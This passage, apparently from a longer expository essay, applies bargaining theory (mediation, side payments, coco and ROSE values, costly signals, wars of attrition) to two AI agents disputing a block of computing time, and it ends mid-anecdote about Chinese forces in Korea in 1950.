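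The same gap appears when B can have many types. Fey and Ramsay examine a model by Reed (2003) in which A makes a single offer and B's chance of winning can lie anywhere in a range. If every chance between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely, a fixed split can guarantee peace when the two sides' costs of fighting total at least 0.2, but a single offer chosen by A guarantees it only when they total at least 0.4.

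In general, a negotiating procedure can guarantee peace if the two sides' chances of winning add up to no more than 1 plus the combined costs of fighting, where each chance is what that side's strongest type expects against an average opponent. In the example, the chances are 0.7 − 0.4q for A and 0.7 for strong B, and the combined costs are 0.2, so the condition holds when q is at least 0.5. Fey and Ramsay find that the same condition applies if fighting can stop for further bargaining and then resume.

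An outsider can make up a shortfall by adding to the prize. At q = 0.25, A expects 0.5 from a fight and strong B expects 0.6, so the cluster's operator could keep the peace by adding computing time worth 0.1 to any settlement. The operator would have to add this every time, including the three times in four when B is weak, whereas fights under A's own low offer would waste only 0.05 on average. Fey and Ramsay note that when fighting wastes little and differences in strength are large, the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

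An agent that fights at someone else's expense makes peace harder to guarantee. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) adds leaders whose own costs of war differ from their citizens', which changes what they demand in return for peace. Penalties leaders face at home for backing down do not affect whether guaranteed peace is possible. In the computing cluster example, suppose each agent counts only half of its owner's cost of fighting and decides alone whether to settle. Strong B then demands at least 0.65, A values a fight at 0.65 − 0.4q, and peace can be guaranteed only if q is at least 3/4.

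### What a mediator adds

When peace cannot be guaranteed, a good procedure can still make fights rarer. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) looks for the procedure with the lowest probability of war. Each of its two players is either strong or weak, and only that player knows which. Players of the same type are equally likely to win a war, a strong player would rather fight a weak one than accept half the prize, and war destroys part of the prize. The paper concentrates on cases in which strong players are rare enough that an even split would not keep the peace.

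Hörner and colleagues first consider an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement once the players have agreed to take part. The best arbitrator sometimes lets two players fight when both claim to be strong, because otherwise weak players would claim to be strong too. Hörner and colleagues then replace the arbitrator with a mediator who can only make recommendations, and find that the mediator can achieve the same probability of peace.

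The mediator does this by hiding some of what it has learned. A strong player who knew that its opponent was weak would reject the arbitrator's terms and fight. The mediator therefore sometimes recommends an even split when one player is strong and the other weak, just as it does when both are strong. A strong player who receives this recommendation cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, so it has no reason to refuse.

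The same device works for A and B, although only B has private information. Suppose q is 0.25 and B privately reports its type to a mediator.

| B's report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Weak | Proposes 0.4 for B with probability 0.8, and 0.6 for B with probability 0.2 |
| Strong | Proposes 0.6 for B with probability 0.6, and quits with probability 0.4, after which the agents fight |

If B is weak and says so, it expects 0.44. If it claimed to be strong, it would get 0.6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise a fight worth 0.2, which also averages 0.44. When the mediator proposes 0.6 for B, weak and strong opponents are equally likely, so A values a fight at 0.4, the same as it would get by accepting. When the mediator proposes 0.4 for B, A knows that B is weak, but its share of 0.6 equals what it would expect from fighting a weak B. Both agents are therefore willing to accept every proposal.

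A fight now happens with probability 0.25 × 0.4, or 10 percent, compared with 25 percent when A makes its own low offer. No voluntary procedure can reduce the risk further at this value of q, even if an arbitrator enforces the terms. If the mediator passed B's report on to A, A would never let a weak B have more than 0.4. The mediator would then have to quit after half of all "strong" reports to keep a weak B honest, and the risk of a fight would be 12.5 percent.

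A would not choose this mediator if it could make a final offer instead, because it expects only 0.5 from mediation and 0.65 from its own low offer. The mediator must also be able to quit permanently. When it quits, A learns that B is strong. A would then prefer a split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B to a fight, and strong B would be no worse off with that split than with fighting. But if they could always agree on that split afterwards, weak B would have nothing to lose by claiming to be strong. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to quitting.

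Their mediator is also unbiased, has no information of its own and has no money to spend. They compare it with one or two rounds of direct talks, in which the players report their types to each other at the same time. Mediation is never worse than these talks, and it leads to fewer wars when conflict is costly or uncertainty is large. They suggest this may help explain why outsiders mediated 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 percent of those after 1990. The advantage depends on the players' strength being hidden. In earlier work where their costs were hidden instead, Fey and Ramsay found no benefit from a mediator who meets the two sides separately.

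### Paying a rival to leave

One agent could also pay the other to give up its claim to the whole block. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2026) studies such payments before an *all-pay auction*, a contest in which the side that spends more resources wins and neither side gets its spending back. Each player privately knows how much it values the prize, so the model covers hidden resolve rather than hidden strength. The resources lost in fighting depend on how hard the players choose to compete.

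In one version, player 1 offers player 2 a payment to leave. Peace is certain only if player 1 offers the same amount whatever its valuation and every type of player 2 accepts. Under some conditions, this is an equilibrium for a range of amounts. But Lu and colleagues show that such an equilibrium always depends on how player 2 would interpret an unexpected offer. Player 1 is tempted to offer slightly less, hoping player 2 will take the lower offer as a sign that player 1 would compete fiercely. For any peaceful payment, player 2 could hold some belief that would make a slightly lower offer profitable for player 1.

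In the other version, player 1 asks for a payment in return for leaving. Lu and colleagues assume that player 2 attributes an unexpected request to the type of player 1 most eager to make it. Under this assumption, the only request that can guarantee peace is the lowest value player 2 might place on the prize. If player 2 values the block between 1 and 1.5, for example, player 1 must ask for exactly 1. Every type of player 2 would accept 1, so player 1 has no reason to ask for less, and a higher request would exceed what the block is worth to some types.

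Peace can be more secure in this version. Player 1 is already collecting the most that every type of player 2 would pay, so it gains nothing by lowering its request. Under further limits on how widely the valuations vary, no deviation is profitable under any belief that either player could reasonably hold. Lu and colleagues contrast both versions with Zheng (2019), in which a neutral mediator proposes the division and can secure peace with many different proposals. Unlike the mediator, player 1 keeps whatever it saves by changing the terms.

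### What a protocol designer can infer

If q is below 1/2, the designer of a protocol for A and B cannot guarantee peace by adding rounds, richer messages or a better order of offers, and would have to change one of the conditions behind the result. An operator could block jamming altogether, an option that states do not have, or subsidise settlements. The limit also disappears if B can prove its strength, because a weak B could no longer pass for a strong one.

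If q is between 1/2 and 2/3, a fixed split can guarantee peace when letting A make the offer cannot. To choose the split, the designer needs to know what strong B would expect from a fight and what A believes about B. If six in ten opponents are strong but A thinks only three in ten are, A values a fight at 0.48 and will reject a split that leaves it with 0.4. Several splits may also work, and the theory doesn't determine which to choose. At q = 0.7, for example, B's share could be anything from 0.6 to 0.68. Kalai and Kalai's coco value, which divides gains according to each side's best threat, is one proposal for choosing among them.

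None of these results predicts how often real agents will fight. They assume that agents play an equilibrium, and language-model agents may not. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that Agent2Agent, a widely adopted standard for communication between AI agents, specifies how messages travel but does not ensure that negotiations are efficient or hard to manipulate. They tested two language models in an auction where bidding one's true valuation is always the best strategy. One model bid its true valuation in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but bid its exact valuation in only 3.3 percent of trials.

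The item still went to the right bidder every time, so the inexact bids did no harm. Similar errors could matter more in a procedure like the mediator's, where weak B does equally well by lying or being honest, and A does equally well by accepting or fighting. A designer who expected small errors could give the agents a clear reason to report honestly and accept, for instance by having the mediator quit more often and giving A slightly better terms when B is weak. This would lead to somewhat more fights than the theoretical minimum.

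## When is a settlement based on threats stable?

If q is 0.7, A and both types of B prefer a fixed split to a fight as long as B's share is between 0.6 and 0.68. One way to choose the share is a *threat-based settlement*, whose terms depend on what each agent could do to the other if they did not agree.

A settlement based on threats is stable only if no agent would rather fight, no agent could get better terms by changing its threat or misreporting its type, and no agent wants to reopen the deal after it reveals something about an opponent. A change that helps meet one of these conditions can make another harder to meet.

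When A knows that B is strong, most of these problems disappear, because B has no private information to misreport and the deal reveals nothing new. A fight would waste 0.2. If the agents settle and split that 0.2 equally, B gets 0.7 and A gets 0.3, which is 0.1 more for each than fighting. But either agent might still get better terms by threatening something worse than an ordinary fight.

### Choosing a threat

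John Nash's 1950 rule for dividing gains took the disagreement point, the outcome if negotiations fail, as given. His 1953 version let the two sides choose it. Each side first declares a threat that it must carry out if negotiations fail. The two sides then look for the best joint outcome and share what they gain by avoiding the threats.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a simple formula for cases in which the two sides can pay each other. Suppose that carrying out the threats would leave agent 1 with π₁ and agent 2 with π₂, and that the largest total they could reach together is s. If they share the gain equally, agent 1 gets

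π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Only the difference between π₁ and π₂ affects the terms of the settlement. Agent 1 would therefore adopt a threat that lowered π₁ by 1 if it lowered π₂ by more than 1. Whatever one agent gains by changing its threat, the other loses, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved that every such game has a value. Agent 1 has a strategy that secures at least this amount, and agent 2 has one that prevents agent 1 from getting more. If both choose their threats this way, neither can gain by switching.

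*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor sets up at the airport, which has 80 customers, or at the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
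| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without a deal, both vendors go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns 300 and vendor 2 earns 100. They would earn the most together, 680, if vendor 2 went to the airport, but vendor 2 would then earn only 80.

Kalai and Kalai split each pair of payoffs into a shared part, which is the average of the two, and a competitive part, which is how far each vendor's payoff is above or below that average. For example, 600 and 80 become 340 for each, plus 260 for vendor 1 and −260 for vendor 2. The best shared part in the table is (340, 340). In the competitive part, vendor 1 does best at the beach whatever vendor 2 does, and vendor 2 limits its loss by going there too, so that part is worth (100, −100).

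Adding the two gives the *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value, which is (440, 240). To reach it, vendor 1 works at the beach, earns 600 and pays 160 to vendor 2 for staying at the airport. Both vendors do better than they would without a deal.

Neither vendor can improve these terms with another threat. If vendor 2 threatened to go to the airport, a deal would gain nothing, and vendor 2 would get only 80. If vendor 1 threatened to go there, its settlement would fall from 440 to 360. Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten each proposed a way of settling such games, and Kalai and Kalai point out that all three give the same answer when side payments are possible.

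The vendors only threaten to do what they would do anyway, but the method also counts threats that an agent would rather not carry out. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, agent 1 can cooperate or refuse. If it cooperates, agent 2 chooses between the payoffs (1, 5) and (2, 4), where agent 1's payoff is listed first. If it refuses, both get nothing. Without binding threats, agent 1 cooperates and the payoffs are (1, 5). If agent 1 can bind itself to refuse, the coco value is (3, 3), so agent 2 has to pay 2 to agent 1.

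The settlement also depends on how much a threat hurts the agent making it. In a variant of the example, agent 2 can respond to a refusal in a way that leaves agent 1 with −1, and agent 1's settlement falls to 2.5. Lloyd Shapley's older method gives agent 1 a settlement of 3.5 in both the original example and the variant, because it includes the harm to agent 2 but not the harm to agent 1. Under the coco value, an agent may gain nothing from a threat that always hurts it more than it hurts the target.

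### Getting honest reports

*Cooperation and Competition in Strategic Games with Private Information* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) extended the coco value to agents that know different things. Each agent gets half of the largest total that the two could expect if they pooled their information, adjusted by that agent's value in the competitive game, where the agents keep their information to themselves.

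*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, a longer paper by Kalai and Kalai (2011), analyzes a case in which one vendor knows the weather. Vendor 1 now earns $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 earns $2. Customers at the airport want 40 hot dogs. Customers at the beach want 200 if it is sunny and none if it is cloudy, and sunny and cloudy weather are equally likely.

If vendor 1 shares what it knows about the weather, vendor 2 can go to the beach on sunny days and stay away on cloudy ones. The best total is then 440 on sunny days and 80 on cloudy ones, which averages 260, or 130 each. In the competitive game, vendor 1 goes to the beach only when it is sunny, and vendor 2, which doesn't know the weather, always goes there. That game is worth −15 to vendor 1 and 15 to vendor 2, so the settlement gives 115 to vendor 1 and 145 to vendor 2. If neither vendor knew the weather, the settlement would give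 them 95 and 145. Vendor 1's knowledge therefore raises its own payoff by 20 and leaves vendor 2's unchanged.

Vendor 1 must still be willing to report the weather honestly. Kalai and Kalai give two protocols that achieve this, one for agents who commit before they learn their types and one for agents who commit afterward.

If two agents commit before learning their types, they agree to split their total earnings equally, with an additional fixed payment from the weaker agent to the stronger one that they calculate from the prior. Each agent then learns and reports its type, and they take the actions that maximise the expected total. A false report cannot change the fixed payment and can only reduce the total, and the lying agent receives half of that total. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium as long as everyone can observe the agents' actual payoffs.

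Agents that already know their types need a stricter protocol. An agent that wants to take part submits two sealed envelopes, one with its reported type and one with the action it would take if the two agents competed. An agent that declines must also commit to a competitive action. If either declines, both carry out their competitive actions and keep what they earn. If both agree, they open the envelopes and choose the best joint plan. Afterwards they share the total equally and adjust the shares by what their competitive actions would have earned them. Each agent must choose its competitive action before it sees the other's report, so it can't use an honest report to choose that action.

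| | Agents commit before learning their types | Agents commit after learning their types |
|---|---|---|
| What must become known afterwards | The payoffs they actually received | Those payoffs, and the ones that every other combination of actions would have brought |
| How they set the adjustment | In advance, from the prior | Afterwards, from the sealed actions |

The agents can keep their types secret. For example, vendor 1 does not need to publish its forecast, because everyone will eventually see whether the sun shone. The proofs also assume two agents with finitely many types and actions, a common prior, enforceable commitments and a currency that both value equally.

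The stricter protocol has equilibria other than honest participation. If each agent expects the other to decline, neither gains by agreeing, so any equilibrium of the original game remains possible. Kalai and Kalai show that every equilibrium in which both agents take part gives them at most the coco value, but they do not show that the agents will take part.

### Why verification makes the difference

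Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that bargaining over private valuations must miss some worthwhile trades if nobody can ever check the valuations. Kalai and Kalai apply the coco value to a similar case, in which a manufacturer privately knows what an item costs to make and a distributor privately knows what it could sell for. Either can refuse to trade, so neither has a competitive advantage, and the coco value gives each half of the profit.

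Suppose the item costs 40 to make and sells for 60. Each firm earns 10 if both report honestly. If the manufacturer claimed a cost of 50, they would still trade, and the accounts would later show a profit of 20 for them to share equally. If it claimed 70, they would not trade and it would lose its 10. So the manufacturer can lose by exaggerating but never gain. Kalai and Kalai's method requires reliable accounts, which they acknowledge are often hard to get. It also excludes valuations that stay private forever, such as the pleasure of owning a work of art.

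Hidden strength is harder to check than a cost, because two agents that settle never find out who would have won. Kalai and Kalai suggest a solution in an example about professional wrestlers. The winner of a match gets $1,000, and the two share a $500 bonus if they put on a choreographed show instead of really fighting. Each wrestler may feel especially strong without the other knowing. They could hold a practice match in private and agree that its winner will end up with $1,250 and its loser with $250. If the odds are the same as in a real match, each wrestler gets their coco value on average, whatever either of them knows.

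A and B could do something similar by running a mock contest on a few spare machines and giving the winner the whole block. Strong B would expect 0.7, weak B 0.3, and A 0.7 − 0.4q. Each would expect 0.1 less from a real fight, so all of them would agree to the contest, even when q is below 1/2. No procedure that relied only on B's word could guarantee peace in that range, but the mock contest can because a weak B cannot win it as often as a strong one.

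### Reopening the deal

The loser of the mock contest gets nothing, though, and would rather fight for real unless something holds it to the result. A longer test would reduce this problem. Suppose A and B run 25 mock contests, and B gets 0.7 if it wins at least 13 of them and 0.3 otherwise. The test would misjudge either type less than 2 percent of the time. Each share is within the bargaining range for the type it is meant for, so neither agent would want to fight after a correct result. A misjudged or borderline case could still end in a fight.

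When q is 0.7, several possible settlements compare as follows.

| B's share | Does every type prefer it to fighting? | Would B report honestly? | Does it survive if A learns B's type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 for either type | No, strong B would fight | B reports nothing | No |
| 0.64 for either type | Yes | B reports nothing | No, A would fight a weak B |
| 0.3 or 0.7, depending on what B says | Yes, if B is honest | No, weak B would claim to be strong | Yes |
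| 0.3 or 0.7, depending on a reliable test | Yes | B has to show its strength | Yes |

If fighting is the only threat and the agents settle before B learns its own strength, the coco value gives B a share of 0.58, which is 0.1 more than B expects from fighting at that point. But if B later learns that it is strong, it would prefer to fight, because it would then expect 0.6. The agreement therefore needs to be binding.

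An agent can reopen a deal by attacking or by proposing a replacement. *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges and Serrano, 2011) describes a test of whether a deal survives proposed replacements. A mediator privately offers the agents a new plan, and the old deal stands unless everyone involved accepts. Each agent should therefore judge the plan assuming the others have accepted it, which may reveal some of their private information. The old deal passes if no plan has an equilibrium in which the agents involved sometimes accept.

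Any peaceful split of the block between A and B passes the test, because it uses the whole block. Any type of B that gained from a replacement would gain at A's expense, and A would take this into account before accepting. A deal under which the agents sometimes fight, as they do when the mediator quits in Hörner and colleagues' model, is more vulnerable to replacement, because both agents would rather replace the fight with a split.

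This test assumes that the old deal stays in place after a failed proposal and that nobody learns anything from the failure. Forges and Serrano say there are good reasons to explore other assumptions. If A could fight after hearing B's answer, B would have reason to be careful about what it reveals.

### More than two agents

With three or more agents, groups can make threats too. Kohlberg and Neyman treat each possible group as one player against everyone else. A group's threat power is the largest margin by which it can guarantee that its total payoff exceeds the others' total. The group containing everyone has no opponents, so its threat power is the largest total payoff available.

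Kohlberg and Neyman calculate an agent's value by averaging the threat power of all groups of each size that include the agent, then averaging the results across sizes. With two agents, this gives the coco value.

Suppose agents C and D each earn 1 from a cluster. Agent E earns nothing, but it can shut down either or both of the others without losing anything. E alone can reduce everyone to zero, so its threat power is 0. E and C together can keep C's 1 and leave D with nothing, so their threat power is 1. The same is true of E and D. All three together can earn 2. E's ability to destroy what the others produce therefore gives it a value of (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1, half of the total, and C and D keep 0.5 each.

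Kohlberg and Neyman apply their method to a similar problem, the value of an official's power to grant building permits. They prove that their formula is the only one that satisfies five conditions. One is that every agent's value is zero if no group has any threat power. Another is that an agent gets nothing if it has no payoffs of its own and no effect on anyone else's. E can affect the others' payoffs, so it gets a share. The formula also works when agents have private information, but it assumes that group members pool what they know, so it does not explain why they would be honest with each other.

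### Do such settlements reward building weapons?

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that the coco value gives agents a reason to invent ever worse ways of hurting each other. If one agent finds a costless way to do something the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not doing it.

The same could happen in the computing cluster. Suppose both agents know that B would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. The coco value then gives B a share of p. If B buys software that raises A's cost of fighting to 0.3, B's share rises by 0.1, so B gains 0.05 if the software costs 0.05. A has the same incentive, and after both have bought the software, the split is the same as before. Each agent has spent 0.05, and if bargaining breaks down, the fight will waste 0.6 instead of 0.2.

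Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that an agent can never lose by having more options, which is one of the conditions that single out the coco value. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a wheel would weaken that driver's position, so Diffractor sees no reason why extra options should always help.

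Kalai and Kalai defend the condition with another example. Two neighbours share a lawn, and it is enough for one of them to water it. Whoever does so gets 1 and the other gets 5, so the coco value gives each of them 3 after a side payment. If one neighbour's sprinkler broke and the other had to water the lawn without payment, each would have a reason to break its own sprinkler first. The condition removes this incentive. Without it, agents might stop building weapons and instead disable themselves to get their way, like the driver without a steering wheel.

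Diffractor suggests choosing a fallback that each side would want to carry out, given what the other was doing, and then sharing any further gain equally. This excludes threats that an agent makes only because it expects the other to give in. But there may be many such fallbacks, with very different payoffs, and the agents would have to bargain over which to use. One commenter replied that agents might then change their preferences before bargaining to get a better fallback. The commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when talks fail as the fallback, but noted that nobody observes this if the agents always agree.

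### The ROSE value

The *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction, is a more developed reply to the objection. In its hypothetical setup, a coin toss decides which agent moves first. The first mover chooses an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that produces the largest total. The second mover can then propose a better joint plan, as long as the first mover still gets what it had already secured. Each agent's ROSE value is the average of what it would get in the two orders.

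Let E₁ be the most that agent 1 could extract by moving first, which is the largest total possible after its action minus the most that agent 2 could then get for itself. If E₂ is the same amount for agent 2, agent 1's ROSE value is

½s + ½(E₁ − E₂).

Suppose agent 1 can lower agent 2's payoff by 20 whatever agent 2 does. Using this attack lowers the total payoff by 20, but it also lowers what agent 2 could get for itself by 20. These reductions cancel out, so agent 1 extracts no more than before.

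A *conditional threat*, by contrast, harms agent 2 only if agent 2 does not comply. Suppose B already holds a block worth 10 to B and 8 to A. A cannot take the block but may be able to attack.

| What A's attack can do | A's coco value | A's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cost B 20 whatever B does | 10 | 0 |
| Cost B 200 whatever B does | 100 | 0 |
| Cost B 20 unless B hands over the block | 9 | 4 |
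| Cost B 200 unless B hands over the block | 9 | 4 |

The conditional attack works under the ROSE value because it makes keeping the block worse for B without making it worse to hand the block over. A can get 8, the block's value to A, if it moves first and gets nothing if B moves first, so its average is 4. Increasing the damage from 20 to 200 makes no difference because A's reward depends on what it could take from B, not how much it could hurt B.

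The ROSE value's inventor admits this weakness and calls the value threat-resistant, not threat-proof. The weakness is serious because most extortion is conditional. The ROSE value also changes the terms when neither side needs to be deterred. It gives Kalai and Kalai's first pair of vendors 560 and 120 instead of 440 and 240, even though each vendor threatened only to go where it would have gone anyway. The original proposal also leaves open how to extend the value to private information, so it does not yet determine what A should offer when A doesn't know B's strength.

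### Refusing some threats at random

An agent can also discourage threats by sometimes refusing them. Suppose the other side offers the agent $4 out of $10, which would leave $6 for itself, and the agent considers $5 fair. If the agent accepts such offers slightly less than five times out of six, the other side expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by making an unfair offer. The two sides still reach a deal most of the time.

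The same method works in a game of Chicken with known payoffs. If neither driver swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains nor loses. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who goes straight. This is worth 2 to each driver on average.

Now suppose one driver announces that it will go straight whatever happens. If the other gives in 97 percent of the time, the threatening driver expects

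0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85.

This is less than the 2 it would get from the coin toss, so making the threat leaves it worse off. The threatened driver loses 3.97 on average, much less than the 100 it would lose by always refusing.

These numbers depend on knowing what the threatening driver stands to gain. If it secretly gains 8 when the other swerves, the threat is worth 0.97 × 8 − 3 = 4.76 to it, more than the 3.5 it would expect from the coin toss. To deter this driver, the other would have to give in less than 95.8 percent of the time. A driver that gains 8 has an incentive to claim that it gains only 5. The same problem arises if the other driver underestimates how well the threatening driver could survive a crash. If the threatening driver would lose only 20 in a crash, the threat is worth 4.25 to it even with a gain of 5.

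An agent that is unsure of the payoffs could refuse more often to be safe, but it would then get into more of the conflicts it was trying to avoid. Suppose A considers 0.3 a fair share for weak B and 0.7 a fair share for strong B, and B demands 0.7. If A accepts with probability x, a weak B that makes this demand expects 0.7x + 0.2(1 − x). To keep this from exceeding weak B's fair share of 0.3, x can be at most 0.2, so A would have to refuse the demand at least 80% of the time.

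A must therefore refuse the demand at least four times out of five, even though the demand is fair if B is strong. If q is 0.25, the agents fight 20 percent of the time, which is slightly less often than with A's low offer (25 percent) and twice as often as with the best mediator. A would also have to commit to refusing in advance, because if only strong opponents demand 0.7, A knows that a fight is worth 0.2 to it and would rather accept the remaining 0.3.

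## How can a threat be believed when strength is hidden?

If A refuses demands for 0.7 at least four times out of five, a weak B has no reason to make one, so A can infer that an opponent that does is strong. B's claim to be strong would not change A's offer. The demand is believable because it carries a risk that a weak B does not want to take. Economists call such an action a *costly signal*.

### When a signal separates strong from weak

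Suppose A gives B 0.7 if it thinks B is strong and 0.3 if it thinks B is weak. Weak B would gain 0.4 by convincing A that it is strong. Strong B gains only 0.1 from being believed, because it would otherwise fight, which is worth 0.6 to it. A signal therefore distinguishes strong B from weak B if sending it lowers weak B's payoff by at least 0.4 and strong B's by at most 0.1.

B can meet both conditions by risking a fight, but not by destroying some of its own computing time, because that loss would be the same for either type. A loss of 0.4 would deter weak B, but strong B would rather fight than accept it. The signal has to make weak B lose at least four times as much as strong B. If B gets a fight instead of 0.7, weak B loses 0.5 and strong B loses only 0.1. A demand that leads to a fight 80 percent of the time therefore has an expected loss of 0.4 for weak B and 0.08 for strong B.

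Strong B must also have something to gain from proving its strength. If A makes a single final offer, A will give strong B at most 0.6, which strong B can already expect from fighting. Strong B would then accept no loss to prove its strength.

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, states that in a crisis between states, an action can credibly show strength only if a weak state would be unwilling to take it even if doing so would certainly convince its opponent. Political scientists have studied several such actions, including public statements that make it embarrassing for a leader to back down. Jeffrey Banks proved in 1990 that in a broad class of models, stronger types get better deals only by taking risks that weaker types avoid.

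Slantchev's earlier work describes an exception. The expense of mobilising troops discourages bluffing, and mobilising also improves a state's chance of winning, which makes its opponent more willing to concede. A strong state can then get better terms without running a higher risk of war. B might do something similar by renting extra machines it could use for jamming.

### The war of attrition

When agents differ in how much they value the prize, they can show their resolve by continuing to spend resources on the contest. In a *war of attrition*, both sides spend at the same rate until one concedes and the other takes the prize. The winner spends no more than the loser, because the contest ends when the loser concedes.

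Suppose each agent's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that agent knows it. In the symmetric equilibrium, agents with low valuations quit first. Consider an agent with valuation v at the moment when every opponent with a lower valuation would already have quit. The remaining opponents are spread evenly between v and 1, so the chance that the opponent's valuation lies in the next small step, dv, is dv/(1 − v). The agent gains v if the opponent quits during that step. It is just willing to pay v × dv/(1 − v) to wait for this. Adding up these payments from 0 to v gives the most that it will pay before quitting:

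−v − ln(1 − v).

This is about 0.19 for an agent with a valuation of 0.5 and 1.40 for one with a valuation of 0.9. The second agent is willing to spend more than the prize is worth to it because it cannot recover what it has already spent, so at each moment it weighs only what it would spend next against the chance that its opponent is about to quit.

For example, once the agent has spent 0.9, any opponent still in the contest must have a valuation above about 0.82. Quitting would mean losing 0.9, but following its plan reduces the expected loss by about 0.02, so the agent continues. It spends more than 0.9 in about 18 percent of contests, and in more than half of those it also loses the prize. The plan is still profitable at the outset because most opponents quit much earlier. The agent wins 90 percent of the time and expects a profit of about 0.41.

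The contest gives the prize to whichever agent values it more, but the two sides together waste an average of 1/3 competing for it, half of the 2/3 at which the winner values it on average.

### Knowing one's own stakes

*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies a version in which the two sides risk a shared disaster instead of making payments. The confrontation escalates until one side concedes or it reaches a disaster threshold that neither side knows. The side that concedes gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus its benefit from winning. If disaster comes first, both get nothing.

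The same formula gives each side's stopping point, with accumulated disaster risk in place of payments. If benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a side with a benefit of 0.5 holds out until there is about an 18 percent chance that disaster would already have happened. For a benefit of 0.9, the chance is about 75 percent.

Sorokin and Winter ask what happens if each side gets a more accurate private estimate of its own benefit. They prove that when both sides' estimates improve equally, peace (someone conceding before disaster) becomes more likely and each side's average payoff rises.

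| Range of possible benefits | Probability of peace if neither side knows its benefit | Probability of peace if each side knows its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.286 | 0.533 |

Better information makes some sides concede earlier and others hold out longer, but the accumulated risk each side is willing to accept stays the same on average. The earlier concessions matter more because the confrontation ends as soon as either side gives in.

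Raising the stakes, by contrast, makes peace less likely. In Sorokin and Winter's model, increasing the chance of high benefits, so that the average benefit rises from 1/2 to 2/3, lowers the probability of peace from 0.873 to 0.805. Each side's average payoff also falls, from 1.155 to 1.120, even though winning is worth more. Changing how quickly escalation leads to disaster does not affect the probability of peace, because when the danger rises more slowly, both sides escalate further before conceding.

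The main theorem assumes that the two sides are alike before they receive their information, that their benefits are independent, and that neither gets new private information during the confrontation. Sorokin and Winter also select one of several equilibria by supposing that each side has a tiny chance of never conceding.

If the sides start out alike and only one learns slightly more, the probability of peace still rises, but by half as much. If they start out with different information, the probability can fall when one side learns more. In one example, side 2 knows its benefit exactly, while side 1 knows little about its own except that it averages about 0.5. Peace is then almost certain, because side 1 concedes very early against most opponents. Telling side 1 its exact benefit would lower the probability of peace to 0.873.

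The theorem does not cover hidden strength, because if B learned more about its own strength, it would also learn more about A's chance of winning. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about information that is relevant to both sides' payoffs.

### Learning by fighting

Two agents that meet repeatedly can learn about their relative strength from the results of their fights. Suppose B does not know its own strength either, so A learns nothing from B's willingness to fight. Each win for B multiplies the odds that B is strong by 0.7/0.3. If A starts with q at 0.25, three wins in a row for B raise q to 0.44, then 0.64, then 0.81, and each fight wastes 0.2.

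The evidence accumulates more slowly when the types are closer in strength. If weak B won with probability 0.45 and strong B with probability 0.55, B would need 13 wins in a row to shift the odds as far as three wins do in the original example.

Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, simulate this kind of learning in animals that compete repeatedly for a resource worth 1. In each round, each animal plays either Hawk (prepared to fight) or Dove (not prepared to fight). Two Doves share the resource equally, and a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight, and each has a fixed chance of winning that neither knows at first. A fight reduces the winner's payoff by 0.1 and the loser's by 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, depending on the simulation.

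The learning animals update their estimated chance of winning after every fight. Without an initial bias, an animal that has won one fight and lost four estimates that chance at 2/7. Some animals start out optimistic, as if they had already won 4, 8 or 12 fights. This makes weak animals fight too often, but it stops strong ones from giving up after an unlucky early defeat. Others keep fighting until they are, for example, 95 percent confident that constant aggression is a mistake.

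The most successful learners fought for a limited period and then settled into a stable relationship without fighting. This period lasted longer when the animals were more evenly matched. Some of the least aggressive learners did worse than the rest, and the most aggressive did worse when the penalty for losing was 1.2. Learners also did badly against Grim, a strategy that shares until its opponent plays Hawk, after which Grim always plays Hawk. A learner's first attempt to test its strength therefore ends the sharing.

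These animals learn only from the results of fights, not from an opponent's decision to fight or give way. If the opponent knows its own strength, as B does in the original example, that decision can also reveal something about its strength. An agent that learned from these decisions too might need fewer fights, but its opponent would then have a reason to mislead it.

### Feigning weakness

A strong agent may prefer to hide its strength from its opponent. In the autumn of 1950, the United States had to decide whether to advance into North Korea and risk Chinese intervention. China issued warnings, but American officials saw few of the preparations they expected from a country about to fight. In late November, American commanders in the Far East believed that about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. But China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into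 North Korea, marching at night and hiding from aircraft by day. United Nations forces launched an offensive on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counterattack defeated it.

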